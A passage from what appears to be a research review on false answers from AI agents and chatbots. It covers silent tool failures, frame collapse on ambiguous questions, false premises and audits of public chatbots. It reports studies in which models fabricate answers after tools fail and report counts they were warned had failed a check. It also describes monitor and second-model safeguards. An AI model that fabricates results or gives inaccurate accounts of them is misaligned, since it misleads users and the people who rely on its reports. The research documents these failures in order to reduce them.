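where the sum runs over every type of tool failure f. The experiments estimate the second factor, the chance of a false answer once a tool has failed. The first factor is how often each failure happens in practice, and the researchers chose it themselves when they designed their tests. The audits of real APIs show that silent failures exist but not what share of calls they affect.

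### Why models answer anyway

Instructions that push the model towards an answer are part of the cause. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, dishonest responses rose from 10.17% with neutral instructions to 14.10% with instructions to base the answer on the returned value. The rate reached 24.67% with the standard prompt from CrewAI, a framework for building agents. That prompt requires a final answer most firmly, but it was tested with a slightly different procedure. A stricter version of the researchers' own prompt gave 12.06%, so a stronger demand does not always produce more dishonest responses.

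The instructions also rarely tell the model what to do when there is no usable value. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine frameworks and found that none covered what to do when a tool returned an error or an unusable result. Adding a request to check the payload reduced dishonest responses only to 6.54%, and the model still had no approved alternative to answering. Ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing in a similar way.

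Models also seem to rely more on a tool call's status than on the content of its payload. In Kraishan's experiment, agents noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed arguments at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%. These faults require different responses, but all come with an error message. The one fault without a message went unnoticed much more often.

Even when the harness warned agents that a count had failed a check, they reported it in 64.4% of those runs, according to Dip and colleagues. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Models similarly used web pages that they had recognised as outdated.

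### Remedies when the payload is visibly bad

The simplest remedy is a short instruction to write a status line before every answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or, if the tool returned nothing usable, "retrieval_status: FAILED". In tests by Sethi and colleagues, this instruction cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%, improving 92 of the 688 responses and making one worse. It also worked with the standard prompts of three frameworks, though less well. The rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

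Software can read the status line too. The rest of the response was honest more than 99% of the time when the model wrote FAILED, but the model fabricated in 45.8% to 49.1% of responses that left the line out. A missing line is therefore a reason to withhold the answer.

The researchers credit the improvement to giving the model a named alternative to answering. But the instruction also lists signs of failure, such as a null, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. These closely match the failures in the test, so some of the benefit may come from the list. Because the test included no working tools, it couldn't measure how often the status line would lead a model to reject good data.

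A similar format helped in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, where the model had to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. False claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% for a plain instruction to be open about failures. The plain instruction cut the rate from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model exceeded 2.0%. This test also included only cases where tools failed.

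Developers can also turn a silent failure into a reported one before the model sees it. For example, a program could check that the balance field contains a number and return an error if it contains #Zx!! instead. Sethi and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it. The payload experiment by Kaynar and colleagues supports it, since models fabricated less than half as much after an explicit denial as after partial data. The benefit varied widely by model, with fabrication falling from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for the smallest Llama model.

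Li and colleagues recommend listing the accepted values in the tool's machine-readable description for requests that the server doesn't understand. All 111 invalid requests produced an error when the description contained rules that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rules appeared only in prose. In the agent tests, listing the accepted values for one poorly documented field reduced failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

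An error message is more useful if it tells the agent what else to try. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached warnings to suspicious results and named other tools that could do the same job. Agents completed 28.1% of the faulted ToolMaze tasks with these warnings and 10.9% without them. Without the list of tools, the warnings produced no improvement.

### Remedies when the wrong value looks plausible

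Telling the model to be careful does little against a believable wrong value. Kraishan added a line asking two models to check every result, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, an instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no cue to apply the instruction. The status line would probably have the same weakness, because the payload appears to contain exactly what the user asked for.

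ToolMaze gives a more hopeful result. A prompt that warned of tool failures and described how to recover raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under lasting silent faults from 9% to 34%. The benchmark's silent faults can include impossible values, such as negative stock counts, which a model can recognise without outside information.

#### Trying again

A second attempt helps if the fault has gone away. In ToxicBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of the tasks correctly when the program altered one tool output. Letting it start again and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%, while giving it the first answer to verify raised it only to 90%. Automatic scoring may have understated the accuracy of verification, since human reviewers found the two methods equal on a sample of 20 tasks.

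The benefit came from clean data. In a separate test on public tables, all 48 second attempts were correct when the tool returned clean data, and none of 48 was correct when it returned the same kind of false data again. Dip and colleagues likewise found that repeating every call left 74.4% of answers wrong when the fault was permanent. Repeating calls automatically is also risky with tools that take actions, because it can send a payment or make a booking twice.

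#### Checking one result against another

A better check asks the tool a different question whose answer must agree with the first. For counts, Dip and colleagues use the rule

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 250 human samples, of which 60 are from the liver. A working tool returns 60 for human liver samples and 190 for human samples from elsewhere, for a total of 250. If the tool ignores the organ, it returns 250 both times, for a total of 500, so at least one count must be wrong.

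Dip and colleagues tested several ways of using such a check on the seven downloadable models:

| Safeguard | Wrong answers with a silent fault | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The model reviews each call before it runs | 73.8% | 80.4% |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, with permission to say the count is unknown | 18.2% | 83.5% |
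| Second model sees the check and can block the count | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Harness withholds any count that fails the check | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning began to work when the prompt allowed the model to say that it couldn't determine the count. Without a check, that permission still left 73.3% of answers wrong. With both the warning and the permission, between 0% and 59% of answers were wrong, depending on the model, while withholding the count kept every model below 4%. For the three GPT-5.6 models, withholding the count cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. Telling those models to run the check themselves also nearly eliminated wrong answers, but their accuracy with working tools fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

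Withholding a bad count still leaves the model without the correct one. With a silent fault, the protected downloadable models reported the count as unknown 95.8% of the time, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six new types of fault, it still left 24.5% of answers wrong, down from 61.1%.

#### Asking a second model

A second model helps when it has something to check the answer against. Kaynar and colleagues monitored the weaker agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and code that searched the tools' outputs for each stated value and recalculated totals. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version only asked the second model whether an answer was fabricated, and that model rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

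The combined system only reduced fabrication with partial data from 38.3% to 32.1%. The second model started checking only after an error appeared, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The code couldn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

Dip and colleagues found a similar limit. When a second model could block answers but did not see the results of the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the second model also saw those results, 6.1% were wrong. When it saw them but could only advise, 71.2% were still wrong, because agents usually reported the count anyway.

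One of the simplest safeguards, a program that rejects any filter not on the API's published list, was also the most useful on real APIs. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name, which led to wrong answers in 89.8% of runs. With the program in place, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent could correct the name and try again. Most of the remaining errors involved services that put their filters inside a search phrase, where the program could not detect them.

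## How does an ambiguous question get a true answer to a different question?

HDFC Flexi Cap Fund, an Indian mutual fund, has two plans, Direct and Regular. Both hold the same investments, but the Regular plan charges higher fees, which include a commission for the seller. Over the three years to September 30, 2026, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%. If an investor asks a chatbot for the fund's returns without naming the plan, either number is correct, but only one applies to the investor's plan. On 1 million rupees, the gap over those three years comes to about 29,300 rupees.

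*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) uses the fund to illustrate frame collapse, in which a model commits to one reading of an underspecified question without establishing that the user meant it or telling the user which reading it chose. The answer contains a real number from the model's data, so it passes a groundedness check. The airline customer who asked about a bereavement fare after the flight could be misled in the same way.

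### What a question can leave open

The fund question doesn't specify the plan, the period, whether the investor paid in once or monthly, or whether the fund paid money out along the way. Yadav and colleagues calculated five defensible answers, from 13.66% to 15.67%, depending on these details. They treat a missing detail as material only if changing it would move the answer by more than a set tolerance. Other details can be left unspecified without misleading anyone.

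Outside finance, Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, distinguish six main kinds of ambiguity:

| What is unclear | Example | Why the answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | It depends on the year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several characters share the name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses |
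| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | The answer could be a continent, a front or one battle |
| Meaning | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | The user may want a translation or the name of a cultural symbol |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The US and UK dates differ |

Ambiguous questions are common. In *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the parts of the data that the workers checked most carefully, more than half the questions had several answers. For example, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on November 4, 2001, if the user means the London premiere, and on November 16 if they mean its release in British cinemas. Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after someone had read the relevant pages, so neither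 a person nor a model could have found them from the question alone. But some of the differences the workers found would not have mattered to the person who asked.

### When the data contains one vaguely named number

Yadav and colleagues ran three studies of frame collapse, each changing one part of the model's input. The first tested what happens when a lookup tool returns a number without making clear what it measures. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B each answered 14 questions in three wordings, giving 126 answers. When the tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label, 7 answers were wrong. When it returned a single, vaguely named record whose figure was not the one requested, 96 were wrong.

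One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, meaning money invested minus money withdrawn. The tool returned 84,955 under the name "growth". This was the month's change in total assets, which also rises when share prices rise. GPT-4.1 reported 84,955 as the net inflow, but the correct figure was 29,329.

The researchers call this a mislabel, meaning a real number in a false sentence. In a silent reading, the sentence is true under an interpretation that the user may not have meant. For example, someone who invests monthly might be given the return on a single payment. The 96 wrong answers include both kinds. A mislabel can reverse a conclusion. All nine answers to another question said that a category of funds had beaten the Nifty 50 share index, citing an index return of 7.6% that left out dividends. With dividends, the index had returned 8.9%, more than the funds' 8.2%.

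The difference between 96 and 7 has two possible causes, because the labelled records had clearer names and also contained the right figure. To separate these, the researchers gave three small models the single record again with accurate field names. Mislabels fell from 42 to 10 of 54 when the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method, but only from 59 to 57 of 72 when it held a measure closely related to the requested one, such as the change in assets. Clear names therefore help most when the mismatch is large, although the researchers consider the overall effect only suggestive.

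A good response would have pointed out that the vague record might not contain the requested figure, or asked for clarification. The three models asked the user something in only 1 of 162 answers. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better: it was wrong in 38 of 126 answers and flagged the problem or asked in 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash, another recent model, was wrong in 99, so a newer model does not always solve the problem. The scoring was strict, since an answer that correctly named what its figure measured still counted as wrong if it didn't mention the alternative.

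### Column order, defaults and an old tax rule

In the second study, eleven current models received clearly labelled records for ten funds and answered questions that did not specify the plan or how the investor had paid in. Across all eleven models, 149 of 713 answers chose one interpretation without saying so, and five models produced 140 of the 149. Two of the eleven, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also scored all the answers, and only answers they scored the same way counted. Both named the unspecified detail in every one of their own answers that counted. A model from outside the test reread 160 of these two models' answers and found none that chose an interpretation without saying so.

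Most models that gave both plans listed them in the order of the table's columns. The plan in the first column came first in 130 of 145 such answers. When Yadav and colleagues swapped the columns, the leading plan changed in 61 of 84 matched pairs. The answers labelled both figures, and the researchers did not test whether readers act on the first one. But the order also affected what Grok 4.7 claimed. It called Regular "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers that listed Regular first, and in none that listed it second.

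When nothing in the data settles a detail, models tend to fill it in with a default. In all 81 answers that did not specify how the investor had paid in, the model assumed a single payment, although the investor had written of "investing" since 2021. The third study examined the same tendency in agents that could look up an investor's profile. One investor lived outside India, so a sale of fund units would have paid out 536,350 rupees after the tax withheld from non-residents. When residency was missing from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs, which was 16,484 rupees too high. It never mentioned that the residency was missing.

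The other case involved a tax rule that India replaced in July 2024. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended before the change, kept applying the old rule. It answered correctly in all five runs when the researchers put the current rule in its prompt, and in none of five without it. When a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, the model repeated the result in all five runs.

Making an agent look up the decisive fact was easier than making it use the fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked it up in 10 of 10 runs when a tool or checklist required it, but in only 1 of 10 when a tool's description just mentioned it. With a checklist, GPT-4.1 also looked up the fact in 10 of 10 runs, but it got every answer wrong. The third study included these two models because they had failed in earlier trials. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the fact without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 runs,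 so the study shows how the failure happens but not how often it happens in general.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA collection, 575 of which were ambiguous. Most models identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but the models nearly always gave an answer when asked to answer the questions. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying documents raised accuracy and made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the documents as a sign that the question is answerable. If so, adding retrieval to a system can make frame collapse more likely while reducing other errors.

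The results probably overstate how often the models detected ambiguity without mentioning it, because many of them also labeled clear questions ambiguous, and the prompt in the other test instructed them to answer. The models are also old. The newest from OpenAI is GPT-4.1, and the others include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five more recent downloadable models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They took 142 factual questions and removed mention of the person or thing each was about. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions and answered the rest. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the shortened ones.

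Each question appeared in both forms, so a harder set of questions cannot explain the rise in errors. In the 469 cases where a model answered both forms, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right. The answer key assumed the original referent, so a true statement about some other chief would count as an error. Frame collapse produces this kind of true but misdirected answer. The error rate on the full questions was high partly because 14 of them referred to answer options the models never saw. With those 14 excluded, the error rate rose from 34.1% on the full questions to 48.8% on the ambiguous versions.

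Users would have had little warning. Only 27 of 471 answers to the shortened questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. Hedges such as "I think" were about as common in wrong answers to the shortened questions (27.3%) as in wrong answers to the full ones (22.3%).

These models asked for clarification far more often than those in the earlier study, but the missing information was also easier to notice, because "this chief" has nothing to refer to, while "Who played Annie?" looks complete. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw a similar difference in *LHAW*, a collection of agent tasks with information removed. Agents often made confident wrong assumptions about a vague phrase such as "the file", but deleting the phrase sometimes made the gap more apparent.

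Training a model to reason may also make it less likely to ask for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the user hasn't given the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. On questions without a definite answer, the reasoning models were 24% less likely on average to decline, ask or express uncertainty. They often made up the missing context and gave a firm answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. An invented weight for the dog would be a hallucination in the narrow sense, triggered by the incomplete question. These models are old, and GPT-6.1 Sol's handling of the vague fund records suggests that some newer ones are more careful.

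### Questions that assume something false

Some questions have no correct reading because they rest on a false premise. A system that accepts the premise can add accurate details to a false belief.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim to models in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report with supporting evidence. In tests from December 2025, reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but models still agreed more when the user sounded more certain. With the strongest demands, they failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims.

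Part of this is obedience, because the two strongest wordings asked for an article supporting the claim, but such an article would still mislead its readers. Reasoning models also took a neutral position less often, so their wrong answers tended to be more definite. Of 240 failures the researchers read, 43% presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts. Around 12% contained made-up evidence, almost always in response to the requests for an article.

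One remedy is to list a question's assumptions and check them before answering. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that such methods often reject true assumptions too. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer without any documents, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 32.8% of the true ones. Web search made little difference on these questions. On simpler facts from a public database, the model accepted 76.3% of the true assumptions with web search, so the problem depends heavily on the subject.

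Tests tend to hide this cost because they contain an unusually high share of false premises. Wang and colleagues found a false premise in about 13 of 100 questions from real chats, and weighted the results accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on other questions

With these weights, simply answering the question scored best. The denial of Maduro's capture shows how rejecting a true premise can do harm. But the formula gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, and in medicine it may be worse to endorse a dangerous belief than to question a sound one. The researchers acknowledge that medical questions may also contain false premises more often. The result is a good reason to test any premise checker on ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that simply answering is best in every subject.

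### What people leave out of medical questions

In most of these experiments, researchers removed details or wrote the questions themselves. Real users may leave something out because they don't know it matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems, named conditions that might be relevant, and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

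Given the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without the models. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the group without the models.

Incomplete questions explain part of the drop. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked some of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of these, the participant later supplied more, sometimes because the model asked. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their rate when given the full description. The rest of the drop came afterwards, when participants left correct suggestions out of their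 final answers. A model that asked better questions could reduce only the part of the drop caused by missing information.

Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when tested alone, but the researchers doubt that this would necessarily help users. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms are important, and a medical chatbot needs to be able to interview them too.

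### Can another model catch the wrong reading?

Yadav and colleagues tested whether an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, could detect frame collapse. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol the 162 answers from the test with vague records and varied what other information it received. A field definition here is a neutral description of what one field in the data measures.

| What the judge received | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
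|---|---|---|---|
| Question and intended meaning | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Question, intended meaning and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Question, intended meaning, data and field definitions | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| Question and data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| Question, data and field definitions | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Adding the data alone made the judge pass more wrong answers, 43 instead of 18, presumably because the numbers matched. With field definitions, the judge caught nearly all the mislabels. But a judge in a live system isn't told which meaning the user intended, and without that information GPT-6.1 Sol passed 42 of the 52 silent readings even with the definitions. Passing them was defensible, since a silent reading does answer a vague question as asked. Catching these errors would probably require a rule that every answer must state its interpretation, which the researchers did not test. The judge also rejected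 more than a quarter of the acceptable answers, too many for a company to block answers based on its verdicts alone.

The researchers also tried to prevent the errors by prompting a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to state what the question asked for and what each field measured before it answered. When the records were vague, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53, mostly because the model asked the user a question instead. It did this in 33 cases, up from 1, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. When the data had clear labels and no question was necessary, it still asked one in 21 of 53 cases.

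Whether this is an improvement depends on how annoying a needless question is. The researchers counted each needless question as a fraction of a wrong answer. The prompt beat both doing nothing and always asking only when that fraction was between a half and about one. If needless questions are less annoying than that, the system may as well always ask, and if they are more annoying, the prompt should be left out.

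### Listing the readings or stating the assumption

Min and colleagues favoured listing every plausible answer, each with a reworded question that it answers, to give users a complete answer without prolonging their search. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposed asking a clarifying question, so that the user's reply could select the right reading.

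Listing an answer for each reading works well when there are only two, such as two plans whose returns fit in one sentence. It gets harder when each reading needs its own research. A typical question in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) is which actors from the film *Heat* have won an Academy Award. Several films share the title, so a complete answer requires finding them all, listing their casts and checking each actor's awards. GPT-5 gave the complete set of answers to only 13% of questions with ambiguous names and 21% of questions without them, so ambiguity was not the main difficulty. Most of the answers the tested models listed were correct, but they left some out, and a user may believe that an incomplete list covers every possibility.

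The easiest remedy is to state the assumption. "14.72% a year for the Direct plan" is only a few words longer than "14.72%" and gives an investor in the Regular plan a chance to notice the mismatch. Stating the plan helps less if the investor doesn't know that there are two. None of these studies measured how often users notice a stated assumption and correct it.

Yadav and colleagues recommend combining the remedies. A system should first use the information it already has about the user. If a detail that affects the answer is still unclear, it should state which interpretation it used and name the alternatives. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data can't provide one. This order seems sensible when the answer fits in a few lines. It is less suitable for an agent that is about to work for an hour or make a payment, because a wrong assumption is then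 harder to undo.

### Too many questions and too few

The inequality for searches, p × H > c, also applies to clarifying questions. Here p is the probability that the user's reply would correct a wrong answer, H is still the harm of the error, and c is the burden of interrupting the user.

Pu and colleagues removed information from agent tasks to create 285 incomplete versions, then measured how much asking the user helped. In one set of 100, which required agents to use various tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every original task in at least one of three attempts. It completed 47% when information was missing, and 78% when information was missing but it had a tool for asking the user.

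Models differed widely in how many clarifying questions they asked. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and raised its success rate from 42% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 32 percentage points, with fewer than half as many questions as GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half its runs and gained 21 points. On a set of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and went from 69% to 91%. An AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38% of the runs where it asked any, and that the two Gemini models asked too few in about 30% of such runs.

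A sentence in the prompt about the user's time also changed how often a model asked questions. When the prompt described a supervisor who was waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks was 25.6 points higher than when it could not ask. When the prompt described a busy executive who should not be disturbed, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added about nine points. Operators can adjust this balance without retraining the model, but they have to decide how much progress justifies an interruption.

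#### Training a model to ask

Prompts did not give a small model good judgement about when to ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on questions about financial tables, of which about 16% were ambiguous. When a prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 41.0% of the clear questions and only 32.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its answers were worse when a prompt made it always ask than when it never asked.

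The researchers then trained the model with a method called CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the measure does not change during training. In one example, the user asked for an "operating loss carryforward", and the table listed figures for 2018 and 2019. When the model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request and the model answered wrongly. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" led the user to give the year and the model to answer correctly, and only this kind of question earns much of this reward.

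The other reward teaches the model when to ask for clarification. It adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. There is no bonus for answering a clear question directly, because that could teach the model not to ask.

After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. When trained without the second reward, it did so on only 17.1% of the ambiguous ones. But clear questions are much more common than ambiguous ones. Out of 1,000 questions with the same mix, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on, it asked for clarification less often, on 5.6% and 9.4%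 of them.

Li and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and their method needs training questions that people have already marked as clear or ambiguous. Like Pu and colleagues, they replaced the user with a language model that knew the missing detail and replied accurately. Real people are harder to help, as Bean and colleagues found when they repeated their medical experiment with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. An investor who has never heard of the two plans may not be able to answer "Direct or Regular?", so it would be better for the system to look up the plan in the investor's account.

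## How often do systems in public use give false answers, and do we know why?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created a fault and measured how the model responded. Auditors of public chatbots grade the answers first and then have to work out what caused the errors. Failure rates in audits since late 2025 range from 0% to 90%, largely because the audits count different things.

### News questions

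The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Public broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries taking part. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages, but the main results cover the 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions.

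The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. All four assistants had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. They differed much more on sourcing, where Gemini had significant problems in 72% of its answers and no other assistant exceeded 24%.

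The test may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suspects that Gemini did this in response to the request. Few ordinary users would make such a request, so the 31% figure may be too high for everyday use.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. The October 2025 figures described products that were a year old by July 2026, when the EBU was still citing them (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance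 frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reports a newer test that gives a better picture of current chatbots. In February 2026, researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79.3%, and was at least 88.9% in each of the other five languages. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

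### Voting questions

Two audits of US voting information appear to contradict each other. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers from six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Their headline figure of 29% covers only the 900 answers to ordinary questions in English. Of these, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. A language model compared each answer with one the researchers had prepared from official sources, and then seven analysts graded the answer.

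The models did worse in Spanish, with 55% of answers complete and accurate, compared with 71% in English, mostly because the Spanish answers left out conditions or deadlines. Outdated or inaccurate answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18% compared with 12%. When the question was simply whether people could vote by mail in a given state, 77% of the English answers were complete and accurate, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones.

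*AI and Elections* (2026), by the pro-democracy organisation States United, has more encouraging results. In September and October 2025, the organisation found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search summaries and 8.2% of answers from ChatGPT. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 answers.

The second round differed from the first, which asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were in six states. The second asked a wider range of questions in three of those states. Partway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claim that could be false. At least 79 of the 402 answers were like this. Google's change doesn't explain ChatGPT's improvement, which may well be real.

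States United also graded completeness separately from accuracy. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, but these omissions did not count as errors. De la Fuente and colleagues' rules would have counted an omission against the model if it could lead a voter to make a mistake.

The remaining difference probably comes from the questions and the models. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because election rules had recently changed there, and they asked about details such as how to fix a mismatched signature. Their most accurate model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 89% of its English answers were complete and accurate. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the date of an election will probably get the right one. Wrong answers are more likely with other models and with procedures that changed recently.

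### Political news, viral claims and personal finance

The highest failure rate comes from Forum AI, a startup that tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 3,136 prompts. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of the answers about the US midterm elections had a material flaw. A factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet counted as a material flaw, so an answer could fail without containing a false statement. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, reports that nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which experts had helped to build. Anthropic responded that it would welcome reviewing the underlying data.

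*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a September 2026 test by Saturn, a UK company that supplies AI to more than 750 financial advice firms and so has a commercial interest in how reliable general chatbots appear. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models five times each. To pass, an answer had to include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Saturn reported that the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

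Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about viral claims before and after publishing its own checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not calculate an error rate. For example, Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of Tel Aviv. Some errors persisted after the fact check was online. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used APIs, older models and prompts that supplied only a link.

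NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims already in circulation. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero, according to a NewsGuard statement that the EBU quotes. Because they were answering more prompts, the share they answered without repeating the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%.

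It is hard to tell whether this has improved since, because the claims differ from one test to the next and the results do not form a trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in May 2026, on only ten false claims. The chatbots mostly pushed back in the NPR test from August 2026, which used 30 questions that two NewsGuard researchers helped write.

### Why the rates differ

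Much of the spread disappears when the audits are compared on false statements alone:

| Audit | Headline failure rate | What counted as a failure | Answers with false or outdated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 45% | Any significant problem, including sourcing and context | 20% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | 29% | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| States United, 2026 | 0% | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
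| Forum AI, elections | 90% | A factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 36% |
| Saturn, in Randall | 57% | Anything required that was missing or wrong | At least 5% |
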